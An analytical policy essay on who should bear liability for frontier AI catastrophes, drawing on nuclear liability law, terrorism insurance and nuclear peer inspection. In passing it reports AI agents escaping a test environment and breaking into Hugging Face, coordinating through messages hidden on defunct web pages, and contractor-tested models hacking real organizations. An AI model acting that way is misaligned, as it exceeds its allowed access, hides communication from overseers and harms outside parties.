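Lawmakers have to decide whose liability a catastrophe policy covers before insurers can write it or an industry can share its cost. Nuclear law assigns liability to the company that runs the reactor. The choice is less obvious for frontier AI, because one company may train a model, another may build a product on it, and a third may use that product.

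### Why the choice is easy for a reactor

A reactor stays in one place, and one company holds the license to run it. Under the Paris Convention, the operator is whichever company the national authority designates, normally the license holder. A court must accept that designation, according to the official commentary, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020). Victims therefore never have to argue about which company on the site was in charge. They can also usually tell where radiation came from. In 1986, Swedish scientists detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet government announced an accident, and wind patterns indicated its source.

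The operator also controls the reactor. Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, used this to justify excusing suppliers from liability in a 1959 report. They reasoned that a supplier loses control of a part on delivery, so liability for it should pass to the operator too. No other industry had excluded suppliers in this way, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brief Historical Context*.

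American frontier developers are not required to hold a comparable license, but a law could still identify them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests defining them by their spending on AI research or computing, and counts five to ten such companies in the United States. The paper proposes this definition for safety regulation, but it would also work for liability.

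Control is a harder problem. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and cut off their access, much as an operator can shut down a reactor. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is more like the supplier in the 1959 report, because it gives up control on delivery.

### Trout's case for the developer

Trout would make frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. In most cases a developer could not defend itself by showing that the victim had been careless, but it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage afterwards.

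Trout argues that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. He relies on studies of ordinary AI accidents, which found that a business using an AI system can do less to prevent harm as the system becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than the business does. He says this is even clearer for catastrophes, but cites no separate evidence.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a more even split between developers and deployers, the businesses that put a model to work. Developers know how their models tend to fail, but not how people will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. The cheapest precaution therefore depends on the accident. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon and can filter requests, while a customer can add little. To stop an agent from shutting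 down a power grid, the grid company may only need to require a person's approval for certain commands. Trout's claim is therefore convincing for the weapon but not for the grid.

He also expects less litigation, since nobody would have to divide the blame among several companies before victims were paid. The Nuclear Energy Agency gives the same reason for channeling in nuclear law. Channeling might help even more with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users.

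But victims would still have to show whose model caused the harm, which can be difficult. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, according to Porcaro. If a disaster involved models from two developers, lawmakers could borrow the Paris Convention's rule for accidents with more than one operator. Under that rule, victims can claim against any or all of the operators, who settle their shares afterwards.

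Trout's insurance argument is more persuasive. Suppose insurers will risk $500 million in total on one AI catastrophe. If the developer, the cloud company, the agent's builder and the deployer each need a policy, insurers might offer each $125 million. Victims who could prove a case only against the developer would collect $125 million from insurance. With one liable party, the whole $500 million would be available, though insurers could still owe businesses for their own losses in the same disaster.

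### Who pays when others are involved

How well developer-only liability works depends on how the catastrophe happens. Suppose one causes $10 billion of damage, the developer could pay all of it, and each agent builder or testing contractor involved is worth $500 million.

| Case | What victims recover under ordinary tort law | Who else could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a hosted model | $10 billion if the developer was careless, otherwise almost nothing | The criminal |
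| Another company builds an agent on the model | $10 billion if the developer was careless, up to $500 million if only the builder was | The builder and the deployer |
| Strangers modify a published model | $10 billion if publishing it was careless, otherwise whatever the strangers own | Anyone who modified or hosted it |
| A thief steals the model | $10 billion if the developer's security was careless, otherwise almost nothing | The thief and any company storing the model |
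| A contractor's test harms outsiders | $10 billion if the developer was careless, up to $500 million if only the contractor was | The contractor |

If the law required $10 billion of cover, victims would recover the full amount in every case under either developer-only liability or economic channeling, provided they could show whose model it was. Most of that improvement comes from strict liability and compulsory insurance, which Congress could impose on developers without excusing anyone else from liability. Porcaro's proposal, for example, would hold the model's host and its user liable together. Making one party exclusively liable would help mainly by freeing insurance capacity.

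Economic channeling would give other companies little more reason to be careful than developer-only liability would. If a company that built an agent lost in court, the case would take up its time and hurt its reputation, but cost it no money.

Developer-only liability works best when a criminal uses a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls and which customers reach over the internet. The developer can refuse the criminal's requests and close the account. The criminal faces prison under any of these rules, so the threat of damages would rarely add much. Under ordinary tort law, the developer could argue that the crime was the real cause of the harm. In a related case, British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging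 Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Florida's June 2026 complaint against OpenAI does not rely on carelessness alone, because it pleads strict liability as well as negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The case is much weaker when another company has built an agent on the developer's model. The builder decides what the agent can reach and when it must ask a person for permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the dangers of AI systems increasingly come from this added software and the computing power behind it, as well as from the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the builder also needs the developer's assurances about how the model behaves, so both companies have to take care.

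Ordinary tort law would let victims sue both the developer and the agent builder. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective software and components, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Developer-only liability would excuse the builder. The Paris Convention's transport rules offer a possible compromise. A carrier of nuclear material can become liable in the operator's place if it asks to, the operator and the authorities agree, and it has the required insurance. A large agent builder could take over a developer's liability on similar terms. If a small builder couldn't get the insurance, the developer would remain liable.

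Open weights are harder to fit into the regime. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can run or retrain the model. The developer cannot withdraw the copies, even if strangers remove the safeguards and someone uses the altered model in an attack. It can take care only before publication, by testing how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Developer-only liability would give it a strong reason to run that test, but would also make it answerable for changes it never saw, for as long as anyone kept a copy. Some developers would probably stop publishing even safe models.

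Exclusive liability would also excuse a rich company that modified the model and sold it. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem for high-risk systems by treating whoever substantially modifies one as its provider. Similarly, when nuclear material passes through several plants, the Paris Convention generally makes the last operator in charge of it liable. An AI law could transfer liability to an insured company that modified a model, but leave it with the original developer if the modifiers were anonymous or had no money. If the developer were beyond the reach of the country's courts, victims would need to keep their ordinary claims against everyone else.

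If someone steals nuclear material, the operator of the plant it came from normally remains liable under nuclear law. If the same rule applied to stolen model weights, victims would be compensated without a trial over the developer's security, and the developer would have a strong reason to improve that security. *Catastrophic Liability* draws a narrower lesson from nuclear precedent, that operators should be liable when their security was inadequate. Under that rule, victims would have to prove the security failure, as they would under ordinary tort law, and a court might still decide that the thief's crime excused the developer.

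Unlike stolen fuel, a stolen model can be copied, so one theft could lead to several disasters years apart. The thief might also be a foreign government, and the Paris Convention exempts operators from liability for damage directly due to armed conflict. If developers had the same exemption, victims of a wartime attack with a stolen model might have nobody to claim compensation from. Exclusive liability would also protect a cloud company that stored the weights from claims, though it would still have to convince its other customers that its security was good.

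### The 2026 testing incidents

In 2026 several AI models harmed outsiders before their developers had released them or while contractors were testing them. Irregular, an Israeli company, tested the hacking ability of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A configuration mistake gave the models unintended internet access, and they broke into real organizations' systems, as Martin reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). Irregular said the same problem caused the incidents at all three developers. Google also disclosed unauthorized access during a security test, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

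Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the affected organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything until it contacted them. Victims of a disaster would know that something had happened, but they too might need a developer's records to learn whose model was responsible.

Both the contractor and the developers contributed to these incidents. Irregular, the contractor, made the configuration mistake, but its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the models compounded it by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Irregular has roughly 45 employees and has raised about $80 million, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. If a similar mistake caused $10 billion of damage and a court held only Irregular liable, that $80 million would cover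 less than 1 percent of the damages.

There are good reasons to make the developer liable for a contractor's test. Few small companies would test dangerous models if one mistake could bankrupt them, and the developer chooses the contractor and can insist on checks. But a mistake by one contractor, Irregular, affected three developers. An insurer that covered all three could face three claims from the same error, so channeling liability to developers does not fully prevent an insurer's losses from adding up.

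In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models escaped from the company's own test environment, so developer-only liability and ordinary tort law would both point to OpenAI. But it is unclear which law would give Hugging Face a claim. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that victims of such incidents might sue under the federal computer fraud statute, which contains a recklessness standard. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argues that negligence may fit better, because nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in. That seems right, because the statute's recklessness standard applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

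The lawsuits so far may not settle the matter either. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. The group bases its right to sue partly on what it spent dealing with the incident, and Hugging Face is not a party. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," as Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Recent AI laws are also moving away from the idea that an AI system's autonomous action breaks the chain of human accountability, according to *Acting with AI* (2026).

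California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" but, as its title indicates, does not seek damages on Hugging Face's behalf. OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

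### Keeping everyone else careful

The main objection to exclusive developer liability is that deployers would have less reason to be careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that doesn't have to pay for accidents will tend to spend too little on preventing them.

Suppose a deployer's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the $10 billion disaster, for an expected harm of $10 million a year. Requiring a person to approve dangerous actions would cost $1 million a year and halve the risk, preventing $5 million of expected harm. A deployer worth $20 billion would pay for the approvals if it expected to be held liable under ordinary tort law. In the same position, a deployer worth $500 million would not, because halving the risk would save it only $250,000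 a year. Under exclusive developer liability, neither deployer would gain from paying. Exclusivity therefore weakens the incentives of large deployers most, since small ones already had too little at stake.

Deployers would still be liable for accidents too small to trigger the special regime, and some precautions against small accidents also prevent large ones. For example, a person who checks an agent's commands might catch both a billing error and an order to shut down a power station. But liability for small accidents would not give deployers a reason to take precautions that matter only in a catastrophe.

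An exception for intentional wrongdoing would help very little. Under the Paris Convention, an operator that has paid victims can recover the money from an individual who meant to cause the damage, but not from that person's employer. The exception therefore covers saboteurs, who rarely have billions of dollars, but not careless companies. It also would not apply if an AI agent caused a disaster that no person had intended.

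Developers could instead use contracts to make their customers careful. The Paris Convention lets an operator recover from a supplier if their contract expressly allows it, and a developer could demand a similar term from an agent builder. Standard AI contracts already commonly disclaim responsibility for a model's outputs and make customers responsible for how they use them, according to Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), although that approach is under pressure where AI performs important business functions.

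An indemnity from a company worth $500 million would cover only a small part of a $10 billion loss. A developer would do better to require precautions, such as human approval for dangerous commands, as a condition of access and to cut off customers who ignored them. Neither measure would work against thieves or strangers who modify open weights, because they have no contract with the developer.

The most effective reply would be to let the developer, or its insurer, recover damages from any company whose carelessness contributed to the disaster. Victims would still be paid without waiting for the companies to settle their dispute. The Paris Convention generally bars such claims because every supplier would then need its own insurance, and foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell to India when it allowed them.

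Congress could reduce that problem by allowing recovery only from large companies, such as those worth more than $10 billion. These companies are the most likely to respond to the threat, and they could pay substantial sums without using up insurance that developers need. The threshold would have to count the whole corporate group, because otherwise a large deployer could run its agents through a small subsidiary, much as Detroit Edison and its partners put their reactor in a separate company.

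## What event would bring the regime into force?

A law that makes developers alone liable for catastrophes has to define a catastrophe. When one occurs, the special regime would replace victims' ordinary tort claims with a strict-liability claim against the developer, with damages capped and partly paid by other developers. Victims of lesser harms would keep their ordinary claims.

Suppose a special regime applied once damage reached $1 billion and capped liability at $15 billion. Suppose also that victims suing under tort law had a 60 percent chance of proving that the developer was careless, and that the developer could pay in full. After a $1.2 billion disaster, victims could expect $720 million under tort law and the full $1.2 billion under the regime. After a $40 billion disaster, they could expect $24 billion under tort law but only $15 billion under the regime. Victims would therefore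 want the regime to apply to a moderate disaster but not to an enormous one.

### Two thresholds in nuclear law

Price-Anderson avoids part of this problem because its insurance and cap apply without anyone having to declare a catastrophe. They cover any "nuclear incident", which broadly means any event in which the hazardous properties of nuclear material cause injury or damage. The higher threshold, the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", affects only whether defendants lose the defenses that Congress targeted in 1966.

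To declare an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the NRC must find both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage. The regulations in eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* set thresholds for both. A release is substantial if, for example, someone outside the site could have received a whole-body dose of more than 20 rems. Damage is substantial if at least five people outside the site die or are hospitalized with radiation injuries within 30 days. It is also substantial if one person loses at least $2.5 million, if total losses reach $5 million, or if 50 or more people each lose at least $5,000, with a total of at least $1 million. The dollar figures have not changed since 1968.

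The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took more than a year to decide that Three Mile Island did not qualify. Its staff calculated the dose for an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was strongest. According to the NRC's *Determination* (1980), even that person's doses would have been roughly 4 to 25 times too low to meet the radiation test. The highest dose any real person received was probably about 0.075 rem. Lawyers for local residents proposed using a child who stayed downwind at the site boundary throughout the 43 days of iodine releases, but the NRC rejected this scenario as unrealistic. Since the accident had failed the radiation test, the NRC made no finding on damage.

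The accident would probably have passed the damage test. The regulations count the cost of protective measures such as evacuation, and insurers eventually paid about $42 million for claims and health studies, more than eight times the $5 million threshold. The NRC acknowledged that an even worse accident could wreck a plant and force a wide evacuation while releasing little radiation. Under its rules, victims of such an accident would still have to prove fault wherever state law required it.

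The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the NRC to change the criteria in 1979. The NRC proposed three alternatives in 1985, then withdrew them all in its *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). It explained that when Congress wrote the provision, people expected a nuclear accident to release a lot of radiation quickly. Three Mile Island had suggested that a slower accident could also be catastrophic, but the NRC concluded that the Act still required both a substantial release and substantial damage. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) criticized the result and the delay. An AI law could have the same problem if Congress based its definition only on the kind of disaster it found easiest to imagine.

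### A terrorism program that has never certified an attack

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act leaves the decision to one official. According to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the Treasury secretary must consult the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, then certify that the attack:

- was an act of terrorism;
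- was violent, or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure;
- caused damage in the United States, with exceptions for some aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions;
- was committed by one or more individuals trying to coerce the population or influence the government.

The secretary cannot certify an attack that causes less than $5 million of insured losses. Even after certification, the government pays nothing until the industry's losses from certified attacks reach $200 million in a calendar year. The secretary's decision is final, courts cannot review it, and nobody else can make it, according to the text reproduced in the House Committee on Financial Services' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026).

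As of September 2025, no secretary had certified an attack and the program had made no federal payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing was not certified, perhaps because insured property losses were small. So although the program's trigger is carefully drafted, there is no evidence of how well it works.

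The definition fits cyberattacks poorly. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* summarizes a 2025 GAO report, which found that many cyberattacks might not count as violent or dangerous, might lack a clear intention to coerce, or might raise doubts about where the damage occurred. The GAO suggested that any federal program for cyberterrorism might need to be separate and have clearer criteria. An attack by an AI agent that no person intended could also fall outside the definition, because no individual would have committed it "as part of an effort to coerce" anyone.

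Congress is considering a deadline for certification. A bill that the House passed in June 2026 would give the secretary 90 days after publishing a notice of review to certify an attack. Hermann writes that the notice would be due within 30 days of the attack, but the bill counts the 30 days from the start of the secretary's review. It doesn't say when the review must start, so a secretary could avoid the deadline by never starting one. The Senate passed its own version in September, which keeps the program's existing structure, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*.

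### Three definitions for AI

An AI law would need to define its trigger in a way that separates catastrophes from everyday harm, by size, type or both. In nuclear law, the term "nuclear incident" can cover every radiation claim against a reactor and little else, because radiation is an unusual cause of harm. An AI law that similarly covered every harm from a model would apply catastrophe rules to misread scans and wrong invoices.

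Trout suggests several criteria for his Critical AI Occurrence. A law could set a monetary threshold, name particular technical failures, list threats such as biological or nuclear weapons, or specify who or what must suffer the harm, such as critical infrastructure. He does not choose among these or propose a figure, so drafters could start from his definition, but a court could not yet apply it. His is the only one of the three definitions that includes near misses.

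Recent laws and bills use figures. California's 2025 frontier AI law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
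- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

A federal bill backed by Anthropic uses similar figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relies on reporting by Politico. The bill covers bioweapons, cyberattacks that use AI, and loss of control over a model.

These thresholds have a different purpose from a liability trigger. California requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and the federal bill would let a judge stop a model's release. Both involve assessing what a model might do. Under a compensation regime, people would have to count the deaths and losses that had occurred and decide whether a model caused them.

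CSIS wants Congress to specify in advance a category of failure in a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other companies build), a threshold for total losses, and an official who decides whether the regime takes effect. All three requirements are sensible, but CSIS leaves their details to Congress.

### Applying the definitions to four cases

The table below treats California's definition as if it were a liability trigger, which the state did not intend.

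| Case | Trout | California | CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack costs businesses $8 billion in sales | Yes, if lost income counts | Doubtful | Yes, if misuse counts as a model failure |
| One defect costs 200,000 businesses $10,000 each | Only if the losses are one event | No | Yes, if the law adds the losses together |
| Chatbots harm users' mental health over many years | Probably not | No | Probably not |
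| The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face | Possibly, as a near miss | No | No |

In the first case, a criminal uses a hosted model to shut down a payments network. Nobody dies, and businesses lose $8 billion in sales. California's definition counts damage to property and loss of property, and a court might decide that lost sales are neither. It also covers a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so the attack might not qualify if the criminal supervised each step, even though the victims' losses would be the same. The federal bill appears to avoid the oversight problem by including attacks that AI merely enables. Under CSIS's wording, the attack might not qualify because a model that followed the criminal's instructions may not have malfunctioned. Congress would have to specify that complying with a dangerous request counts as a failure.

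In the second case, an update makes a popular model miscalculate payroll taxes, causing $2 billion in losses. California's definition does not apply, because a bookkeeping mistake involves no weapon, crime or loss of control. CSIS had this type of shared failure in mind, but the law would also have to set a period for adding up losses. If the losses arrived evenly over 100 days, any three-day period would contain $60 million. If the law counted losses over a full year, the total would reach $1 billion on day 50. Some businesses might have settled under tort law by then, and Congress would have to decide whether to reopen those settlements.

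Under Trout's definition, it would be unclear whether 200,000 mistakes are one occurrence or many. Insurers and policyholders fought over a similar question after the September 11 attacks, when one jury treated the destruction of the World Trade Center as one occurrence under some policies and another jury treated it as two under others. It may be better to leave the payroll defect to ordinary law, since a large developer could pay $2 billion and businesses could prove their losses from payroll records.

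In the third case, companion chatbots make some users more isolated and depressed over several years, without any accident. Tran classifies AI harms by how complex they are and how long a response takes, and compares slow, widespread harms to environmental damage, which insurers have struggled to cover. Nuclear law can handle cancers that appear decades after an accident because the release of radiation can be dated. But a chatbot user might have talked to a dozen versions of a model, with no conversation that clearly caused the illness.

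CSIS's approach could add up such losses over many years, but it would be unclear which year's insurance should pay. Courts spent decades on this question in cases about asbestos, which can cause disease long after a person inhales it. An AI law should probably exclude slow harms explicitly. Otherwise, a developer facing thousands of ordinary lawsuits could argue that together they were one catastrophe and that the cap applied.

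The fourth case is a real event, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Several of them worked together and left messages for one another on defunct web pages and old wikis, according to Tom's Hardware. The intrusion was a serious loss of control, but no deaths were reported, nor any damage near $1 billion. Only Trout's definition could include it, and only if someone decided that it "easily could have" caused a catastrophe. Hugging Face could argue that the same agents might have entered a hospital's network, and OpenAI could reply that they did not. At Three Mile Island, the NRC could compare an unlikely scenario with measured doses of radiation, but no similar measurement exists for how close an AI system came to disaster.

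The one practical benefit of certifying the intrusion is that Hugging Face would not have to prove fault. But the losses would not need a cap or a pool, and exclusive liability would excuse any other company whose carelessness had contributed. Near misses are better grounds for requiring reports and investigations than for bringing the regime into force. CSIS notes that Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Congress could also apply strict liability to near misses without capping it, much as Price-Anderson separates the waiver of defenses from the cap.

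### What an unclear trigger can cost

The dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers shows how long an argument over classification can last. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through Ukrainian accounting software and disabled thousands of Merck's computers. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, but insurers including ACE American refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts by governments.

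In *Merck v. ACE*, the New Jersey courts had to decide whether this exclusion, written with conventional warfare in mind, applied to malware. A trial court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in 2023, finding that the exclusion required some kind of military action. The remaining parties settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and, according to CSIS, the day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

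Merck could keep operating while it waited, but many victims of an AI catastrophe could not. Merck also benefited from courts' general practice of interpreting an unclear exclusion against the insurer that wrote it. No equivalent rule favors victims when Congress writes an unclear definition. CSIS warns that litigation over the trigger could take up an AI program's first decade. One private contract dispute is weak evidence for that forecast, and a single early ruling might settle what the words mean. But if catastrophes are rare, the first group of victims would have to wait for that ruling.

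### Who should decide

The developer that caused a disaster would usually want the regime to apply. Its insurer and the other developers would pay much of the compensation, and the cap would limit the rest. A developer with strong evidence that it had been careful might prefer tort law, where it could win and pay nothing. The other developers would nearly always argue against certification, since they would owe money for an accident they did not cause. Insurers' positions would depend on which of their policies had to pay.

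Certifying an attack as terrorism creates similar conflicts. It can bring federal money to an insurer, but it can hurt a business that declined terrorism cover, because the business's policy may exclude certified attacks.

A Treasury secretary would have a financial reason not to certify an AI catastrophe if the government had also promised to pay part of the losses. The secretary would also need outside help to judge whether a model had caused it. An expert regulator would judge that better, but the NRC's experience shows that it might still be slow. The NRC's procedure usefully lets any affected person, reactor owner or insurer petition for a decision. Its drawback is that if the NRC publishes a request for information and does not decide within 90 days, the answer is automatically no unless it extends the deadline.

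Under the Anthropic-backed bill, an independent evaluator reports that a release is dangerous, the Commerce Department presents the evidence, and a federal judge decides whether to stop it. Congress could adapt this process for compensation. The evaluator would need access to the developer's records. The bill lets developers pay their evaluators if the payment does not affect the evaluators' independence, but an evaluator deciding whether billions of dollars were due should probably be paid from public funds.

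The law could also leave less to judgment by using a published formula to establish whether deaths or losses had passed the threshold. The experts would then decide only whether a model was a substantial cause. If they missed their deadline, victims could receive provisional payments from the developer's insurance, so a delay would cost the insurer money instead of leaving victims with nothing. The pool and the cap would not take effect before a final decision. Courts could hear appeals without stopping the provisional payments, which would avoid both Merck's long wait and the terrorism program's ban on review.

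Congress could test a definition of the triggering event before any disaster. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers to estimate their losses, and Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI. Legislators could apply a draft definition to those scenarios to see whether it left out an attack on payment systems or included a payroll error, and revise the wording if it did.

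## Could frontier developers insure and police one another?

If a catastrophe used up one developer's insurance, a nuclear-style regime would make its competitors pay. Supporters expect this threat to make AI developers watch one another, as American reactor owners have done since 1979. Reactor owners' inspections of one another have had real consequences, but they take place under a regulator that can close plants. The owners also share the cost of an accident across 95 reactors, while only five to ten American companies train frontier models.

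### Three private bodies and a license

American Nuclear Insurers sells reactor owners the primary policies that pay the public's claims. It is a joint underwriting association, a group of insurers that pool their money to cover an unusual risk. American Nuclear Insurers (2021) told the Department of Energy that it was probably the only source of this cover in the United States. According to its *Engineering for Safety*, the engineers who inspect sites for it stay in touch with the NRC and the industry's own inspectors to avoid duplicating work.

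Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer owned by the reactor owners it insures. It covers their own losses, such as the cost of cleaning up a damaged plant. Regulations require at least $1.06 billion of this cover per site, and only NEIL sells it, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that NEIL aims to hold enough money to pay two full losses. If that is not enough, NEIL can charge members up to ten times their annual premium, though it never has, according to the credit rating agency AM Best (2024). Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral. A pool run by American Nuclear Insurers reinsures part of NEIL's property cover.

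The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, to raise operating standards. INPO inspects and grades plants, recommends changes and circulates good practices, but it doesn't sell insurance. Utilities lend it some of their engineers. It relies mostly on peer pressure, since executives dislike getting a bad grade in front of other executives.

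INPO has more power than a normal trade association because an owner that left it would lose its insurance and put its license at risk. The NRC requires owners to carry on-site insurance, only NEIL sells it, and NEIL requires its policyholders to belong to INPO. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, NEIL also uses INPO's findings when it sets premiums.

### How Philadelphia Electric lost its leaders

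The best-known example of INPO's power is its confrontation with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees describes it in *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1996 book about the industry's self-regulation. According to Trout's summary of Rees's account, INPO orchestrated the firing of the company's chief executive and chief operating officer by sharing its unheeded warnings with the board and the NRC. Documents from the time suggest that the firings took more than two years to bring about and that the NRC did much of the work.

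In December 1985 an INPO study found 431 shortfalls at Peach Bottom, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then wrote to the company's chairman, John Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low" and that he did not expect them to improve, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 and sent Everett its own warning about complacent operators. In March 1987, after a tip that operators were sleeping on duty, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

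Pate wrote again on January 11, 1988, this time to a committee of the company's board. He called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation," and INPO asked the company to make the letter public. By then the shutdown had reportedly cost Philadelphia Electric $58 million. The company's president, John Austin, resigned on February 3, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a group critical of the industry. Everett was still chief executive when the company filed its *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988) later that month. Joseph Paquette had replaced him by the time the company reported its progress to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

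*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says INPO leaked damaging information to the NRC. This is misleading for at least the January letter, which Austin himself forwarded to the NRC on January 29 with a cover note saying it raised no new substantive issues.

INPO's second letter probably did force Austin out, since he resigned within a month. But its first warning had achieved little, and the second reached a board whose plant was already closed and losing money. The NRC then proposed a record $1.25 million fine for the company and smaller fines for 33 operators (Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). It let the plant restart in April 1989, after the company made what it called radical changes (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). An AI equivalent of INPO would have no such regulator behind it unless Congress created one.

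### Did peer review make reactors safer?

American reactors have run much better since INPO began work. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and have averaged around 90 percent since the early 2000s. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

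It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. The NRC rewrote its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans after the accident. Operators also gained decades of experience, and some troubled plants closed. From the late 1990s, companies that specialized in nuclear power bought plants from local utilities, and many of them earned money only when their reactors ran. Every American owner joined INPO, so researchers have no uninspected reactors for comparison.

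Trout treats INPO as a success in his 2024 and 2025 papers and in the 2026 report he led on AI insurance. All three rely heavily on Rees and a few later studies, so they amount to one line of evidence. INPO has also missed serious problems. It and the NRC had both inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years before workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the cooling water.

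Peer pressure can also keep safety information from the public. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the trial began to reveal poor practices at both companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that other reactor owners pressed for a settlement to stop the bad publicity, and the case ended abruptly. If one AI developer's failures hurt the reputations of the others, they would have the same reason to keep those failures quiet.

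### Two proposals for AI

In the Lawfare article *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the other frontier developers cover the liabilities an insolvent one cannot pay. He takes the idea from state guaranty funds, which make surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's policyholders. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. He expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices, paying for outside audits and sharing tools that make models easier to control.

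Friedman's formula would mostly measure a developer's size. A developer that doubled its spending on safety would still owe the same share, and a small, reckless one would owe little. Friedman wants safer developers to pay less, but the formula would also have to include inspection results, such as how often a model's safeguards fail under testing, to achieve that.

Sharing losses can make companies less careful. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) models a contest in which a contestant may cheat and a manager bears part of the fine. Sharing the fine can reduce cheating if the expected fine (its size times the chance of having to pay it) is high compared with the gain from cheating, but if it is low, sharing never reduces cheating and can increase it. AI developers could face a relatively low expected fine, because a catastrophe is unlikely in any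 one year and the reward for releasing a better model is large.

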